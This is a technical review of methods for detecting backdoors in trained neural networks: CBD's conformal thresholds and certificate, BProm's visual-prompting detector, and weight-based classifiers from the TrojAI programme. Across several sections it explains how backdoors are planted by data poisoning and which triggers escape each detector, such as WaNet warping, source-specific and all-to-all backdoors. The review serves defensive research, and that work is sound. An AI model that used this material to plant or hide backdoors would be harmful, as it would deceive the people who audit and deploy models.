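Xiang and colleagues discard the shadow models with the largest LDPs because some models trained on little data have very large LDPs, and keeping them would set the threshold so high that real backdoors would go undetected. But the discarded models are clean too, so removing them can push the FPR above its target. Bashari and colleagues show this in a similar setting, where a reference set of normal examples contains some unnoticed outliers. When they removed the highest scores from a set with 5% outliers, they also removed normal examples, and the FPR was 3.6% against a target of 1%. They therefore inspect the highest-scoring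 examples and remove only the true outliers. CBD's auditor cannot do the same, because inspection would find only clean models.

### How often a clean model raises an alarm

A particular pool of shadow models fixes the alarm threshold, and with it the FPR. A lucky draw of shadow models gives a low FPR and an unlucky draw gives a high one. Xiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on this random quantity. If clean suspects do not tend to have higher LDPs than the shadow models, the bound follows the distribution

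Beta(*m* + *l* + 1, *N* − *m* − *l*), where *l* = ⌊α(*N* − *m* + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. Its mean is (*m* + *l* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Under exchangeability, this mean has a simple interpretation. A clean suspect is equally likely to land in any of *N* + 1 ranks, and the top *m* + *l* + 1 of them raise an alarm.

The table works this out for α = 5%. The last column gives the value that the bound exceeds for one pool in twenty.

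| Shadow models | Removed | Alarm if at most this many shadow models score as high | Mean of the bound | Exceeded for one pool in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/11 = 9.1% | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 6/101 = 5.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 15/101 = 14.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 24 | 25/101 = 24.8% | 32% |

An auditor who sets α to 5% and removes 20 of 100 shadow models therefore gets a bound on the false-positive rate closer to 25%. Using more shadow models but removing the same fraction would not help, because the bound approaches α + (1 − α)·*m*/*N* as the pool grows, which is 24% here.

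On CIFAR-10, the observed FPR with *m* = 20 was 25%, almost exactly the mean of the bound. With *m* = 10 it was 20%, and with *m* = 0 there were no false alarms. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 clean suspects, so 25% would be five false alarms. Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. But the arithmetic alone predicts a rate of this size, so the result doesn't need an explanation specific to CIFAR-10.

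*m* is thus the auditor's most consequential choice, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may require prior knowledge. They offer an automatic rule that removes values too far above the pool's median. For CIFAR-10, the rule would remove only one shadow model in 100, and the bound's mean would be 7%. For road signs, it would remove 16.

### Shadow models trained on too little data

In CBD's experiments, exchangeability fails from the start. The auditor had 5,000 images per task, while the suppliers had 39,209 road signs, 73,257 house numbers or 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The bound on the FPR survives because it needs only a one-sided condition, called first-order stochastic dominance. It holds if, for every value *t*,

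Pr[LDP of a shadow model > *t*] ≥ Pr[LDP of a clean suspect > *t*].

The condition requires only that high scores be at least as common among shadow models as among clean suspects, so some shadow models may still score lower than some clean suspects. If it holds, a clean suspect is no more likely than another shadow model to outscore most of the pool, and the percentages in the table become upper limits.

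Xiang and colleagues expect the condition to hold because a model trained on few examples is less robust. Noise makes it misclassify images more easily, and the misclassified images can concentrate in one class. If so, the auditor's shortage of data makes the test cautious, so it falsely accuses fewer honest suppliers but misses more backdoors. Comparing CBD with a variant that keeps the LDP but sets its threshold using suspects known to be clean or backdoored shows the size of this loss. At an FPR of 5%, the variant detected an average of 89.4% of the backdoors. With a threshold from 100 shadow models and *m* = 0, CBD detected 77.8% and raised no false alarms.

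The evidence for dominance is reasonably good but limited. Xiang and colleagues present histograms in which shadow models have higher LDPs than clean suspects on all four datasets they used. They also prove that, for two classes, the expected LDP rises as a classifier's decision boundary moves away from the optimal one in the direction that enlarges the region of the class already favoured under noise. The theorem does not cover a boundary that moves the other way, or the more complicated errors of a classifier with many classes.

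A further experiment tests the mathematics of the bound. Xiang and colleagues trained 300 shadow models on road signs, drew 25, 50 or 100 of them as the pool, and treated the rest as clean suspects. Over 500 repetitions, the FPR stayed within the predicted distribution. The experiment did not test the dominance condition, which held automatically because the pool and suspects came from the same source.

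The shadow models in these tests also shared the suspects' architecture and training settings, and differed mainly in the data. A supplier who uses a different architecture or different settings could produce clean models that are more sensitive to noise than the auditor's shadow models. Those clean models might then have higher LDPs than the shadow models, and the bound on false alarms would no longer apply.

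### Detection results

The main comparison uses the same backdoored models on which MNTD averaged 35.6%, with 20 models for each combination of dataset and trigger. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) with a pool of 100 shadow models. The last column gives the share of backdoors that the certificate, explained below, guarantees will be detected.

| Dataset and trigger | TPR, none removed | TPR, 20 removed | Guaranteed, 20 removed |
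|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, patch | 75% | 90% | 15% |
| Road signs, chessboard | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Road signs, blended | 80% | 95% | 35% |
| House numbers, patch | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| House numbers, chessboard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers, blended | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 45% | 60% | 40% |

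The average TPR rises from 77.8% with none removed to 88.9% with 20 removed. On road signs and house numbers, the extra detections came with no observed false alarms, which is consistent with poorly trained shadow models having pushed the threshold too high. On CIFAR-10, the average TPR rose from 65% to 78%, but the FPR rose from 0% to 25%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many audited models have backdoors.

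CBD's results are not fully comparable with those of other detectors. K-Arm, the trigger search that found 82.8% of these backdoors, had an FPR of 5% on every dataset. CBD with 20 removed has a higher TPR but five times as many false alarms on CIFAR-10. K-Arm also had an advantage because Xiang and colleagues set its threshold using the known labels of the test models. Neural Cleanse used its own threshold and detected 67.8%, with an FPR of 20% on two datasets and 40% on the third. CBD with none removed did better than Neural Cleanse on both measures, without any labelled backdoored models to learn from.

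That result weakens the conclusion, which MNTD's clean-only version seemed to support, that a pool of clean shadow models is not enough. It can be enough if the statistic targets a known effect of backdoors. CBD uses such a statistic, whereas MNTD's clean-only version had to learn a useful one from clean models alone.

### Smaller pools and smaller datasets

Training the shadow models is the slowest part of CBD. A CIFAR-10 shadow model took 31 seconds to train on one graphics card, so a pool of 100 takes about 52 minutes. Xiang and colleagues used only 50 for TinyImageNet, but training them still takes 34 hours.

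They tested whether a smaller pool would be enough, removing about a fifth of the shadow models each time. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger, the TPR was 87.8% with 10 shadow models, 90.0% with 25, 89.4% with 50 and 88.9% with 100. For every pool size, the FPR was 0% on road signs and house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10.

By these figures, ten shadow models look as good as 100, but a small pool is more likely to leave an individual auditor with a high bound on false alarms. With ten shadow models and two removed, the mean bound is 3/11, or 27%, barely more than with the large pool. However, one pool in twenty would have a bound above 51%, compared with 32% for 100 shadow models. Bates and colleagues make the same point about conformal tests in general. The tests' guarantee holds on average over many reference sets, but someone with only one set may have drawn an unlucky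 one.

Reducing the data had a clearer effect. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 shadow models on only 100 images per class, which cut the auditor's CIFAR-10 data from 5,000 images to about 1,000. With 20 shadow models removed, the average TPR across all three datasets fell from 88.9% to 78.3%. On CIFAR-10, the TPR for patches fell from 75% to 35% and the FPR fell from 25% to zero. We would expect fewer detections and fewer false alarms if worse shadow models have higher LDPs, so this test supports the dominance condition more directly than the theorem does.

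Removing 40 shadow models instead of 20 raised the average TPR to 86.7%, with an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10 and 0% elsewhere. But for *m* = 40, the bound on the FPR has a mean of 44/101, or 44%. The observed FPR was low because the poor quality of the shadow models happened to offset the effect of removing so many. An auditor without clean suspects to test on could not confirm that the two effects balance.

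### Unbalanced training data

Poisoning adds images labelled as the target class, which makes that class larger than the others. A high LDP might then reflect the imbalance rather than the trigger. If so, CBD would flag clean models trained on unbalanced data.

To test this, Xiang and colleagues trained two groups of 20 clean house-number classifiers. The models in one group were trained on 3,000 images per class. Each model in the other group had an extra 4,400 images of one randomly chosen class, making that class about two and a half times as large as the rest. The average LDP was 0.445 for the balanced group and 0.429 for the unbalanced one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

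The check rules out a large effect of mild imbalance, but it compares averages, while false alarms depend on the highest values. Real datasets can also be far more imbalanced. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that screen training samples for poison, using digit datasets in which the largest class had between 2 and 200 times as many images as the smallest. For one method, the FPR rose from 17.5% at a ratio of 2 to 84.3% at a ratio of 100. CBD inspects models, not samples, so it need not fail in the same way, but results at a ratio of 2.5 are little evidence of how it would perform at a ratio of 100.

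### What the certificate guarantees

The "certified" in CBD's name refers to a theorem: if a backdoor meets certain conditions, the detector must raise an alarm. The theorem uses four quantities:

- Δ is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. If the change differs between images, Δ is the largest one.
- π is the trigger's robustness. The auditor's *K* images receive the trigger and then noise, and π is the lowest share of noisy copies, over the *K* images, that the model assigns to the target class.
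- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- *S* is the alarm threshold, meaning the shadow-model LDP that the suspect has to exceed.

Start with an image that carries the trigger. At least a share π of its noisy copies go to the target class. Removing the trigger shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by at most Δ. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, limits how much a shift of that size can reduce the share. For every image without the trigger, the share that goes to the target class is still at least

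Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. Since this holds for all *K* images, it also holds for their average, and so for the LDP. If the expression exceeds *S*, an alarm is certain. Rearranged, the condition is

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(*S*)).

Suppose σ is 1, the trigger has size 0.75, and 90% of noisy triggered copies go to the target class. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting 0.75 leaves 0.53, and Φ(0.53) is 0.70. The suspect's LDP must be at least 0.70, so CBD will detect the backdoor whenever the threshold is lower than that. The guarantee is strongest for small, robust triggers, which attackers would normally prefer because small changes escape human notice and robust triggers work more reliably.

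Xiang and colleagues tested the theorem on 50 backdoors per dataset, each triggered by a random pattern of size 0.75 or less. A pattern of size 0.75, spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, changes each value by about 1.4% of the brightness range. The table gives their best results across the values of σ and *m* they tried, so an auditor who must choose those settings in advance should expect somewhat weaker results.

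| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

CBD detected every backdoor covered by the theorem's guarantee. With triggers between 0.75 and 1.5 in size, the share of backdoors covered fell to 68% on road signs and 28% on TinyImageNet, but CBD still detected 100% and 84% of the backdoors, respectively.

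The size condition also explains why the guarantee covered more models for some triggers than for others in the main comparison. The chessboard pattern on CIFAR-10 changes no value by more than 3/255, so its total size is at most 0.65, and the guarantee covered all 20 models. A 2×2 patch changes only 12 values, but each can change by the full brightness range. Its total size can reach 3.5, so the patch, like a sticker on a stop sign, can be a large trigger by this measure. The guarantee covered only 25% of the patch models.

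An auditor cannot check the condition for a particular suspect, because Δ and π depend on a trigger the auditor does not know. The certificate can still rule out some backdoors, though this is far from proving that the model is clean. If the detector does not flag the suspect, any single-trigger backdoor it contains must be too large or too fragile to satisfy the inequality.

### Backdoors outside the guarantee

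Because π is the lowest share over all classes, one resistant class is enough to void the guarantee. An attacker might want the sticker to change the class of stop signs but not warning signs, which would bring π close to zero. Fewer classes would also leak probability to the target class, which would lower the LDP. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that backdoors restricted to one or several source classes were consistently harder to find than those affecting all classes, across the detectors and datasets it tested.

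WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly instead of adding a fixed pattern, escapes CBD altogether. Its trigger differs from image to image and does not survive noise, so the LDP has no robust neighbourhood to detect. Xiang and colleagues argue that this fragility makes WaNet easy to defeat in use. They trained 20 models with WaNet backdoors on each of two datasets, road signs and house numbers, and classified each input by majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies. Even with little noise, the attack success rate dropped quickly, with no clear loss of accuracy on clean images. This protects a user who is willing to run the model 1,024 times per input, but it does not show an auditor whether the model has a backdoor.

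Xiang and colleagues also exclude backdoors with several triggers or several target classes. The four-class example shows why several targets are a problem. If class 1 leaked 0.4 of its probability to class 3, and class 2 leaked 0.4 to class 4, the largest average would be 0.35 instead of 0.55. In an all-to-all attack where each class leaks 0.4 to the next, every class loses as much as it gains, so all four averages would be 0.25, the same as for the clean model. The version of MNTD with simulated backdoors did well against attacks of this kind.

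## BProm: comparing models on an unrelated task

*Prompting the Unseen* introduced BProm, a black-box detector that compares models on a new task, whereas MNTD and CBD compare them on the task they were trained for. The auditor adapts the shadow models and the suspect to classify images from an outside dataset, and expects a backdoored model to adapt badly. Like MNTD's jumbo version, BProm uses both clean and simulated backdoored shadow models, but only about 20 in total.

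### Visual prompting

BProm adapts models by visual prompting, which changes a classifier's inputs without changing its weights. For example, someone might want to use a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. They place each digit in the middle of an ImageNet-sized picture and fill the border with coloured pixels. They also assign an ImageNet label to each digit, so that "tench" means 0, "goldfish" means 1 and so on. Then they tune the border, which is the same for every picture, until the classifier outputs "tench" for a 0 and "goldfish" for a 1.

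In symbols, the prompted model is

*f*ₜ(*x*) = *O*(*f*ₛ(*V*(*x*; θ))),

where *V* adds a border with pixel values θ, *f*ₛ is the frozen classifier and *O* translates its labels. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, tune θ by backpropagation, the same kind of calculation that MNTD uses to adjust its probe inputs. Their default border is 30 pixels wide on a 224×224 colour picture, so it has 69,840 adjustable values. The method grew out of an attack called adversarial reprogramming, in which an outsider repurposes someone else's model.

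### Class subspace inconsistency

In a backdoored model, the target class borders every other class, because the trigger can move an input from any of them into it. Neural Cleanse and CBD also rely on this property. An ordinary dataset has no class that borders all the others. BProm argues that a prompt therefore cannot align the unrelated dataset's classes with those of a backdoored model, a mismatch it calls class subspace inconsistency. If this is right, low accuracy on the unrelated task is a sign of a backdoor.

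BProm's theoretical argument is loose. The paper cites a theorem that bounds the error on the new task by the error on the old one plus a term for how poorly the two tasks align, and it argues that a backdoor increases the second term. But this only raises the upper bound, which doesn't mean the error itself is larger.

The experimental support is better. The developers prompted backdoored models to classify STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With one target class, accuracy was 32.9% for models trained on CIFAR-10 and 27.1% for models trained on road signs. With three target classes, it fell to 23.4% and 19.9%. Larger triggers and heavier poisoning also lowered accuracy. For CIFAR-10 models with a blended trigger, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 39.9% as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 5% to 20%.

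These comparisons include no clean models, so they show a trend among backdoored models but not where clean ones would fall. Accuracy also varied between the three experiments, from 23% to 53% for backdoored CIFAR-10 models, so there is no obvious fixed accuracy below which an auditor should be suspicious.

### From shadow models to a verdict

1. **Train the shadow models.** The auditor has a small reserve of clean data, equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the test set for the suspect's task. For CIFAR-10, that is 100, 500 or 1,000 images. Half the shadow models train on the reserve as it is and differ in their initial weights. The other half train on copies that the auditor has poisoned, all with the same kind of attack.
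2. **Learn a prompt for each one.** The auditor tunes a separate border for every shadow model by backpropagation, using training images from the outside dataset.
3. **Collect outputs.** Each prompted shadow model receives the same random selection of outside test images. The auditor joins its outputs into one list, as in MNTD.
4. **Train a random forest.** This is a large set of decision trees that vote, here 10,000 of them. It learns to separate the lists of clean shadow models from those of backdoored ones.
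5. **Examine the suspect.** The auditor finds a prompt for the suspect using queries alone, collects its outputs on the same images and passes them to the forest.

The detection statistic is thus the forest's vote, not the prompted accuracy. The forest can use any consistent difference between the two groups of shadow models, even one unrelated to class boundaries.

The developers also tried a simpler version, with one shadow model and no reserved data. They report its F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms:

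F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of backdoored models flagged, FP the number of clean models flagged and FN the number of backdoored models missed. It scored 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on road signs. An auditor who flags every model in a half-backdoored test set already gets 0.67, so most of BProm's success must come from the forest.

### Results across datasets and architectures

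In the main tests, the shadow models and the suspects were all ResNet-18 networks, with 30 clean and 30 backdoored suspects. The forest learned only from models with BadNets patches, but the suspects had up to eight kinds of backdoor. The table covers the main tests and several variations. The reserve was 10% in every test for which the developers state its size.

| Suspect's task | Suspect's architecture | Outside dataset | Average AUC | Lowest AUC for any attack |
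|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | STL-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | STL-10 | 0.983 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-18 | STL-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | STL-10 | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | STL-10 | 0.957 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin Transformer | STL-10 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| Road signs | Swin Transformer | STL-10 | 0.962 | 0.800 |
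| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 0.900 | 0.500 |

These are strong results for a detector trained on a single attack. BProm detected WaNet, the image-warping attack that CBD missed, with an AUC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.933 on road signs. MM-BD, another detector that inspects finished models, averaged 0.838 and 0.667 in the same comparison. Most of the other methods screen individual images or training data, so their scores measure performance on a different task. The developers also compare BProm's AUC on CIFAR-10 with MNTD's, but their MNTD figures match those Xu and colleagues published for models with a different architecture.

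BProm also worked when the shadow and suspect models had different architectures. With ResNet-18 shadow models and suspect models built on MobileNetV2, a smaller architecture, it reached an AUC of 1.000 on all three attacks tested.

For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.667 with 2 shadow models to 0.874 with 10 and 1.000 with 20. Using 40 brought no further gain. Training with 20 ResNet-18 shadow models took 4.8 hours, or about 14 minutes per model.

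With only 1% of the test set reserved, which for road signs is about 126 images, or three per class, the AUC was still 1.000 for every attack on CIFAR-10 and road signs. But the F1 score for blended triggers on road signs fell to 0.782. If both scores come from the same models, the forest ranked every backdoored model above every clean one but set its threshold in the wrong place. With 30 backdoored and 30 clean models, that F1 corresponds to about 11 missed backdoors or 17 false alarms. MNTD had the same problem with thresholds.

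The exact figures are uncertain because *Prompting the Unseen* reports different average AUCs in its text and its table. For TinyImageNet, the text gives 0.899 and the table 0.979, and for ImageNet, the text gives 0.9996 and the table 0.957. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a detector that flags none of 30 clean models could still have a false positive rate (FPR) of nearly 10%.

### Backdoors that BProm missed

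The BProm paper acknowledges that the method struggles with all-to-all backdoors, which make a model label each class as the next one. It attributes this to the attacker having more control over how such a backdoor distorts the model. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's own finding that accuracy drops as the number of target classes rises from one to three. On clean-label attacks, which poison images without changing their labels, BProm's scores ranged from 0.78 to 1.00.

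A more puzzling weakness is that BProm can become less accurate when less of the data is poisoned. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 1.000 with 20% of the data poisoned, 0.933 with 10% and only 0.607 with 5%, although the backdoor worked on at least 99% of triggered images at all three rates. This decline alone fits the theory, since prompted accuracy was also higher with less poisoning. But in the main tests, which poisoned just 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 data with blended triggers, the AUC was 1.000. The BProm paper describes detection as stable with minor fluctuations and does not explain the difference.

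Another result suggests that the forest can flag a model whose backdoor does not work. One adaptive attack adds some triggered images with correct labels to make the backdoor less conspicuous. With a 4×4 trigger on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 1.6%, so the backdoor had effectively failed, but BProm still separated these models from clean ones perfectly. It may have detected the effect of mislabelled training images, which would be useful to an auditor looking for any tampering. BProm might then also flag a model from an honest supplier with careless labelling, and none of the clean suspects tests that possibility.

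To test BProm against attackers who know about it, its developers tried very light poisoning and the clean-label attacks, neither of which was designed to defeat it. They write that nobody yet knows how an attacker could train a model to reduce class subspace inconsistency directly.

### Innocent causes of low accuracy

A clean model can also respond badly to a prompt. Bahng and colleagues found that adding a prompt to ordinary vision models gave accuracy about 40 percentage points lower, on average, than training a new final layer on the same models. The results also depended on the dataset. For CLIP, a model trained on images and text, a visual prompt raised accuracy by 83 points on images of house numbers but lowered it by about one point on two other datasets.

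Reprogramming also depends on the model's input gradients, and works better when they are large and aligned, according to the summary of *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022). An input gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. If the gradients for different pictures point in similar directions, one border can shift the outputs for all of them toward the intended labels. Reprogramming usually fails on networks with random weights, so a poorly trained model may well resist it even without a backdoor.

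BProm's reference pool addresses part of this problem because every model is tested on the same outside task, so a hard task should lower the accuracy of both clean and backdoored models. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, which probably helps explain why prompted accuracy was generally higher for CIFAR-10 models than for road-sign models. The good results with CIFAR-100, and with house numbers as the outside task for CIFAR-10 models, show that BProm does not depend on such a close match.

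Road-sign models prompted to read house numbers are the exception. For BadNets, the attack the forest had trained on, the AUC was 0.867 and the F1 score was 0.882. For WaNet, they were 0.500 and 0.667. Assuming 30 suspects of each kind and an AUC calculated from the forest's yes-or-no verdicts, only one pattern of errors fits each pair of numbers. The forest caught every backdoored model in both tests, but also flagged eight of the 30 clean models in the BadNets test and all 30 in the WaNet test. By the same calculation, it flagged four clean models in a test of an adaptive attack and none in the other four tests. Clean models have no trigger, so the choice of attack cannot explain why the number flagged varied. Something else must have changed between tests, such as the clean suspects, their prompts or the forest.

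The pool cannot correct for a clean suspect that is unusually hard to prompt. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, clean suspects averaged 93.7% accuracy on their own task, and backdoored ones between 92.6% and 94.1%. So a simple gap in quality does not explain the high AUC. But it also means the tests contained no weak clean suspects, and the developers did not test whether varying the clean suspects' training recipe caused false alarms.

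### Different prompt searches for the shadow models and the suspect

Backpropagation can find prompts for the shadow models, but a black-box suspect needs a gradient-free search, for which the developers suggest CMA-ES. According to *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate prompts from a multidimensional bell curve and scores each by querying the model. It then shifts and reshapes the curve towards the better candidates and draws again.

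Such a search has trouble when there are many values to adjust. In *Query Efficient Black-Box Visual Prompting with Subspace Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that black-box tuning takes so many queries because visual prompts are large. *ZIP* (2025) tested vision-language models on 11 datasets and found that gradient-free tuning got worse on all of them as the prompt grew. *Black-Box Tuning of Vision-Language Models with Effective Gradient Approximation* (2023) ran CMA-ES for 750 rounds of ten queries each. CMA-ES improved quickly, but its results still fluctuated noticeably late in the run.

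The suspect is therefore likely to get a worse prompt than the shadow models did. A worse prompt lowers accuracy, which is also the supposed sign of a backdoor, so this difference in procedure would tend to cause false alarms. The effect could be large enough to matter. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level*, raised CLIP's average accuracy by 5.2 points over the previous best method by changing only how they placed and trained the prompt. By comparison, enlarging a blended trigger from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels in BProm's experiments lowered prompted accuracy by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on road signs.

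BProm's high AUCs don't show whether the difference in procedure did harm. Clean and backdoored suspects both went through the gradient-free search, so a handicap common to all of them would not change their ranking. The F1 scores are more informative because they depend on a cut-off learned from the shadow models. They were close to 1 in most tests, so the difference did little harm there. But the errors on road-sign models prompted with house numbers were all false alarms, as we would expect if the suspects were handicapped, though a poor match between the tasks could also have caused them.

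Prompting the same model both ways would separate the two explanations, but none of the reported experiments does this. The auditor could also remove the difference by treating the shadow models as black boxes and finding their prompts with CMA-ES. This looks practical with only 20 shadow models, and it needs no extra access to the suspect model.

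## The TrojAI programme: comparing weights with reference models

MNTD, CBD and BProm compare models by their outputs. An auditor with white-box access can compare the weights instead, which requires no probe inputs or task data. The largest trial of this approach took place in TrojAI, the IARPA programme on backdoors, which started in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

### Reference pools supplied by the evaluators

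TrojAI ran as a series of contests, called rounds, each on one type of task, such as classifying road signs, finding objects in photographs, answering questions or controlling an agent in a simulated world. For each round, an evaluation team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, trained a set of models and backdoored about half of them. Competing teams built a detector using some of these models, each labelled as clean or backdoored. They sent the detector to a NIST server, which ran it on a hidden test set. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. To check for this, the evaluators kept a further holdout set.

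Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across the programme. Teams received 1,000 labelled models in the first round and fewer in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model.

The teams used the labelled models as their reference pool. In most rounds, these came from the same production process as the hidden models, with the same architectures, data sources and types of trigger. An auditor who trains shadow models has to guess all of these, so the auditor's own pool will usually give worse results than the TrojAI teams could get with a good reference set.

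NIST scored detectors by AUC and by cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average over all models of the penalty −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes carry a large penalty, which reaches 4.6 when the detector gives the correct answer a probability of 1%. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so a detector can have a good AUC and a poor cross-entropy.

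### Why one weight norm is not enough

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a simple measure of weight size did not distinguish backdoored image classifiers from clean ones in Round 11, even though a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger and might be expected to have larger weights. A network stores its weights in arrays called tensors, typically one or two per layer. Huster and colleagues measured the size of each tensor by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and averaged the norms for each model. The averages for clean and backdoored models overlapped so heavily that detection based on them was 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

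They then gave a random forest each model's full list of norms instead of the average, and it classified 64% of held-out models correctly. The list can show changes that cancel out in the average, for instance when a backdoor raises the norm of one layer and lowers that of another. Huster and colleagues admit that they have no strong justification for why these features work. The forest found a useful combination only because it had labelled examples of both clean and backdoored models. An auditor with only clean models would not know which combination to measure.

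### A linear classifier with millions of inputs

Huster and colleagues went on to use the individual weights. They write all the weights of model *i* as one long list *T*ᵢ and compute a score

*s*ᵢ = *w* · *T*ᵢ + *b*,

where *w* contains one coefficient for every weight in the model and *b* is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*ᵢ)) turns the score into a probability that the model has a backdoor. Logistic regression chooses *w* and *b* to fit the labelled models. Geometrically, each model is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the classifier looks for a flat boundary, a hyperplane, with clean models on one side and backdoored models on the other. The lists line up only for models with the same architecture, so each architecture needs its own classifier.

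Such a boundary almost always exists for the labelled models, whether or not backdoors leave a trace. With a few hundred points and millions of dimensions, a hyperplane can separate nearly any two groups. The useful question is whether it also separates models it was not fitted to, and for that the classifier needs far fewer inputs. Huster and colleagues select them in two steps:

1. **Choose tensors.** They fit a small classifier to each tensor alone, test it on labelled models left out of the fitting, and keep the 25 tensors that do best. Without this step, a table of word representations with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with 64.
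2. **Choose weights.** They treat each remaining weight as a detection statistic, compute its AUC over the labelled models, and keep the 1,000 weights with the largest |AUC − 0.5|. An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one of 0.9, because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient.

### Subtracting a common starting model

In most TrojAI rounds, all models of one architecture began as copies of the same publicly available model, which the evaluators then fine-tuned (trained further on a new task). Huster and colleagues subtract the weights of this reference model, *R*, from those of the suspect and every model in the pool, which leaves the change that fine-tuning made.

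Subtraction alone cannot make the two groups easier to separate with a hyperplane. For any *w* and *b*,

*w* · (*T*ᵢ − *R*) + *b* = *w* · *T*ᵢ + (*b* − *w* · *R*).

Since *R* is the same for every model, *w* · *R* is a constant, which a different choice of *b* cancels. Subtracting *R* shifts every point by the same vector, so any boundary that separated the points before still separates them when shifted by that vector.

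Subtraction can still help when combined with a step that treats models differently. Huster and colleagues also normalise the weights by dividing each tensor by its standard deviation, and found this particularly effective together with subtraction. A small example suggests why. Suppose a tensor in the reference model has the weights 0.50, −0.30 and −0.20. Fine-tuning changes them by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01 in model A. Model B is fine-tuned for longer, and its weights move twice as far in the same direction.

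| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.51, −0.32, −0.19 | 0.52, −0.34, −0.18 |
| Normalised without subtraction | 1.40, −0.88, −0.52 | 1.39, −0.91, −0.48 |
| Change from the reference model | 0.01, −0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, −0.04, 0.02 |
| Normalised after subtraction | 0.71, −1.41, 0.71 | 0.71, −1.41, 0.71 |

Without subtraction, the standard deviation mostly reflects the weights that both models inherited, so the normalised values are close to those of the reference model and the two fine-tunes still differ. After subtraction, normalisation removes the difference in how far the models moved and leaves the direction in which they moved. A backdoor that changes this direction is then easier to detect among models with different amounts of training. Subtraction has to come first, because subtracting a fixed list after normalising would again only shift every point by the same amount.

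The next table compares the full method with a version without subtraction, using AUC on NIST's hidden test models. The last column gives the best result by any competing method.

| Round and task | Labelled models | With subtraction | Without | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
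| 14, simulated agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, simulated agents | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtraction raised the AUC in Rounds 10, 11 and 15, where the models were fine-tuned. It made no difference in Rounds 14 and 16, where the models were trained from random weights and so had no shared starting weights to subtract. Apart from Round 13, these are strong results for a single method, since competitors generally tailored their methods to each round.

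### Hidden units have no fixed order

Models that start from random weights are harder to compare because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. If a layer has two hidden units with incoming weights of 0.2 and 0.9, swapping the units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but its first weight is now 0.9. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them. The hundredth weight in one model may therefore not correspond to the hundredth weight in another, so a classifier that compares weights position by position gets mostly noise as input.

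Fine-tunes of one model largely avoid this problem because they inherit the order of its units, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb that order. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning from a single source made detection by weight analysis significantly easier, because a detector could look for anomalies in the weight changes from that source. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly to make the contest harder and more realistic.

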